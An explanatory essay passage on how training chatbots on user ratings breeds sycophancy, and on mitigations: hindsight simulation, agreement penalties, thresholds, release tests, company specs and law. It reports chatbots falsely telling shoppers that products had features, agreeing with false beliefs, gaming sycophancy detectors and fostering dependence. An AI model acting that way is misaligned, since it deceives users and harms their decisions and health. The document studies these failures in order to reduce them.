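Real outcomes take time, and it would be unethical to let people suffer bad ones for training, so Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to simulate them in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). They trained small Llama models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger Llama model played the customer, bought a product or nothing, and judged which of two conversations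 was better. It made this judgement either straight after the conversation or after learning more about the outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

The researchers scored the true benefit as 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature he needed. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price he paid. Training on immediate judgements made simulated customers more satisfied while the true benefit fell below zero. In one example, no product had 8K resolution, but the chatbot trained this way claimed that two did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said that none did.

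Liang and colleagues then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people, each of whom was asked to shop for a product that met a given requirement. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and a return counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
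|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

On average, people who used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback would have done better to buy nothing. Yet an A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found no meaningful difference between this chatbot and the one it was compared with. Among its users, the researchers couldn't detect any correlation between a participant's immediate rating and how good their buying decision was.

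The simulator must not read the chatbot's reply, or exaggeration in the reply could affect the simulated outcomes too. Those outcomes don't have to be perfectly accurate, but errors can still do harm. If the simulator wrongly treats stopping blood pressure tablets as harmless, training will favour advice to stop them.

Shopping is also an easy case, because one fact settles whether the purchase was a mistake. The man with the tablets may feel well for years before any harm appears. In the simulated advice setting of Williams and colleagues, later feedback even rewarded bad advice, because taking the risks turned out to be pleasant. Hindsight feedback helps only if it covers a long enough period to include the harm. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will need more elaborate simulations.

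A developer could wait for real outcomes instead, but these depend on much besides the chatbot. If better advice raises the share of good outcomes from 60% to 70%, the developer needs about 350 reported outcomes for each of the two chatbot versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If one user in 20 reports back, the developer needs about 7,000 conversations per version.

There is some evidence that the benefit carries over to other tasks. After one model was trained only on shopping, its average score on public tests for invented facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50, where higher is better. Its sycophancy score, where lower is better, hardly improved, going from 0.685 to 0.667.

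### Asking about something other than liking

Hall and Hart's experiment showed that whether users rate a validating or a challenging chatbot higher can depend on what the developer asks. But the question has to be about something the user can observe. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the agreeable chatbot objective about as often as the disagreeing one, so asking whether a reply was fair would not have helped. "Did the code run?" or "Did you send the email as written?" would be safer.

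This evidence is about the questions, not about training on the answers. A chatbot trained on those answers might learn to make people feel they have learned something, even if they haven't. Fewer people also fill in longer forms, and those who do may be less typical of users.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

If ratings favour agreement, the developer can subtract something from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user who is wrong. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large this penalty has to be. They required that training should not make the chatbot agree with a false belief more often than it did before. Among all the models that meet this condition, they looked for the one closest, by KL divergence, to the model that ordinary training would produce. The answer is ordinary training with the reward

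r(y) − λA(y)

where A is 1 if the reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used earlier, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the agreeing and the correcting replies, and

λ = β log(m₁/m₀)

or zero if that is negative.

The same formula applies to flattery in the job-letter example. There, β is 0.5 and m₁/m₀ is 4, so λ is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69. This equals the reward gap between flattering and plain replies, and the share of flattering replies stays at 20%.

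It also doesn't fall below 20%. The open models in the November 2026 study had most of their sycophancy before preference learning began. A penalty of this size would leave that in place, so a developer who wants less sycophancy needs a larger penalty.

The penalty also doesn't control which agreeing replies the chatbot gives. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that correcting replies have a reward of 1, while 90% of agreeing replies have a reward of 0 and the other 10%, which users love, have a reward of 3. With β = 0.5, a penalty of 0.86 keeps the overall share of agreeing replies constant. But among the agreeing replies, the share that users love rises from 10% to 98%. If users love these replies because they are persuasive, the chatbot becomes much more convincing when it agrees with false beliefs, even though it agrees no more often.

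Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. It guarantees only that agreement doesn't rise on average. If the job-letter penalty of 0.69 applied to a request where the reward gap was twice as large, the share of flattering replies would still rise from 20% to 50%.

Developers also need a way to detect both agreement and false beliefs, since a penalty on all agreement would teach the chatbot to contradict users who are right. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, looked for signs of sycophancy in the reward model's internal activity and subtracted a penalty for them from its score. This reduced sycophancy in several open models. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, so it isn't known whether the smallest sufficient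 penalty preserves more of the chatbot's usefulness than a cruder one. They warn that agreement is often implicit or conveyed through selective framing, and that training against any detector risks teaching the chatbot to exploit the detector's mistakes. OpenAI faces the same risk with the sycophancy scores it used as a reward for GPT-5.

A penalty can also target the wrong thing. *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes one for replies that mirror the user's emotions. The reward is

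helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

where similarity compares the emotional tone of the reply with that of the user's message. A similarity of 0.8 costs 0.05, and anything below 0.3 costs nothing, so the chatbot gains nothing by becoming hostile. The paper offers these values as a theoretical starting point. But the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that approval does the harm and warmth does not. This formula would penalise a sympathetic reply that tells someone to apologise, and it would let through a dry one that tells him he did nothing wrong.

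### A threshold instead of a weighted sum

In a weighted sum, enough approval can make up for poor advice. A threshold prevents this by counting approval only when a reply is accurate and safe enough. Here are three replies to the man who wants to stop his tablets, with invented scores from 0 to 1. The weighted sum weights accuracy and safety at 0.25 each and approval at 0.5.

| Reply | Accuracy | Safety | Approval | Weighted sum |
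|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try a week without them and see how you feel" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.700 |
| Sympathises, explains the risk and suggests what to ask the doctor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Recites the official guidance | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.575 |

The dangerous reply has the highest weighted sum. If accuracy and safety must both reach 0.8, that reply fails, and the sympathetic reply wins because it has the higher approval score of the remaining two. If approval were ignored, the official guidance would win, but the man is least likely to read that reply to the end.

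A developer could also have fixed this case by lowering the weight on approval from 0.5 to 0.4. But the same problem could then recur with a reply that had even higher approval or slightly better accuracy. With the threshold, no approval score can make up for poor accuracy.

Using a pass threshold has weaknesses of its own. If every reply to a difficult question fails and all failures get the same score, the chatbot cannot learn which was least bad. The developer can avoid this by scoring failed replies on accuracy and safety, as long as they still score well below replies that pass. Above the threshold, extra accuracy does not raise the score. A reply with an accuracy of 0.81 and an approval of 0.5 scores higher than one with 0.99 and 0.45, so training may push accuracy down towards the minimum. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues removed conversations that a judge model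 had classified as harmful, because the chatbot kept learning from the borderline ones. And if the accuracy score comes from another model, training will favour popular errors that this model misses.

Han and colleagues at Meta suggested this kind of threshold for hearts but did not test it. The argument for it is mostly arithmetic, and a live comparison with a weighted sum would be more informative than any of the examples above.

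### Using ratings to find faults

Developers can also keep ratings out of the reward and use them to decide which conversations experts should read. The experts work out what went wrong, and the developer then writes new tests or training examples. This way, an angry user's low rating can draw attention to a bad answer without training the chatbot to placate angry users.

Experts looking for sycophancy should read replies with a thumbs-up as well as those with a thumbs-down, especially liked replies that an accuracy or safety model scores badly. In the job-letter example, 20% of all replies are flattering before training, but the share is 24% among replies with a thumbs-up and 14% among those with a thumbs-down.

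They also need to know what to look for. Anthropic has a scale that rates how far a conversation could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For beliefs, it runs from giving accurate information, through sycophancy, to confirming delusions. It also records attachment, dependence and vulnerability, which can make the harm worse. Sorting conversations by topic can show where sycophancy is concentrated. In a passage quoted by Willison, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. It described these two topics as exceptions among the kinds of guidance people ask for.

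The main drawback is smaller scale, because experts can read thousands of conversations but not millions. The developer also gives up useful information, such as the signs of wrong answers that Peng and colleagues found in users' follow-up messages. Users' tastes can still affect the chatbot if the developer uses their ratings to choose between finished versions, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

### Keeping tastes in a user's own settings

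If one person wants short answers, the developer can store that preference as an instruction that the chatbot receives only in that person's conversations, so nobody else's answers change. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. It promised to let users choose between personalities and adjust the chatbot's behaviour during a conversation.

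Settings work well for length, tone and level of detail. They are riskier for opinions, since a user can ask for constant praise as easily as for short answers. Personal information can also help a chatbot work out whom to flatter, as the notes about gullible users did in the simulations. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI's revised rules for its models let users ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it expects them to like it.

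A developer that keeps all preferences in settings also learns less about what to offer people who never open the settings. If nine in ten users choose shorter answers, the default is probably too long.

### Tests that can stop a release

A carefully built reward can still go wrong, so the last safeguard is a test that the new version must pass however much users like it. OpenAI promised in May 2025 to let behavioural problems block a launch. Anthropic tests Claude for sycophancy and reports having reduced it. For an update in October 2025, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and published results on emotional reliance. Outsiders need to know not only a model's results but also what score would have stopped its release.

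Whether a new version passes a test can depend on the type of limit the developer sets. In OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules in 3.9% of replies, compared with 1.1% for the previous default. It would pass a fixed limit of 5% but could fail a limit on the increase from one version to the next. Developers should also compare each version with a fixed older one, because if they tolerate a rise of two percentage points each time, five releases can add ten points.

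Dependence is harder to test for than flattery because it takes time to develop. Tests of single conversations would miss effects like those Kirk and colleagues found over four weeks. A four-week trial before every release would be slow, so developers use simulated conversations. These can show whether a chatbot encourages dependence, but not whether people become dependent.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic aim for

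On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, lists the five values the new version is based on: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, care, and human agency (people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves).

OpenAI's Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what someone really wants. The model should consider how a user might react to new information or more time to think, and can point out, for instance, that he may regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of his later view as a decision he has already made. By this standard, a chatbot should tell the man with the tablets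 what could happen if he stops taking them, and accept that the choice is his.

Mowshowitz finds the new version similar in substance to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance in hard cases. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

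*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, presents the Spec as committing the company to optimise for users' benefit and not for revenue. This commitment applies to training, but it doesn't specify how OpenAI measures benefit. The company has described return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is central to Claude's training, though Anthropic warns that the model may not always live up to it. The January 2026 version says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a friend who cares about us is, someone we go back to because they make our lives better and not because we feel compelled to. Claude should not encourage people to use it or rely on it more than is good for them. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to program.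 When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should give that support while encouraging the person to find other sources of support.

Neither company's document specifies how much weight training should give to a thumbs-up or a return visit.

### What the law covers

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users they are talking to an AI if a user might otherwise think it was human, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and regular reminders that the companion isn't human.

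These rules concern disclosure and product features, so a company can comply with them and still train its chatbot to maximise conversation length. An early draft of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed.

Another Californian bill, AB 1064, came closer to regulating the training objective. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that could foreseeably prioritise validating the child's beliefs over accuracy or safety, or engagement over the bill's other safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that such broad restrictions might end up banning minors from using these products altogether.

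The European Union's AI Act prohibits systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if these distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This could apply to a chatbot that became manipulative through training, though someone would have to prove both the technique and the harm. The Act doesn't prohibit rewarding engagement in itself.

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.ai's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots, how the chatbots generate replies, and how they test the chatbots for harm before and after release. Such an inquiry can reveal information about training, but it doesn't restrict what a company may reward in training.
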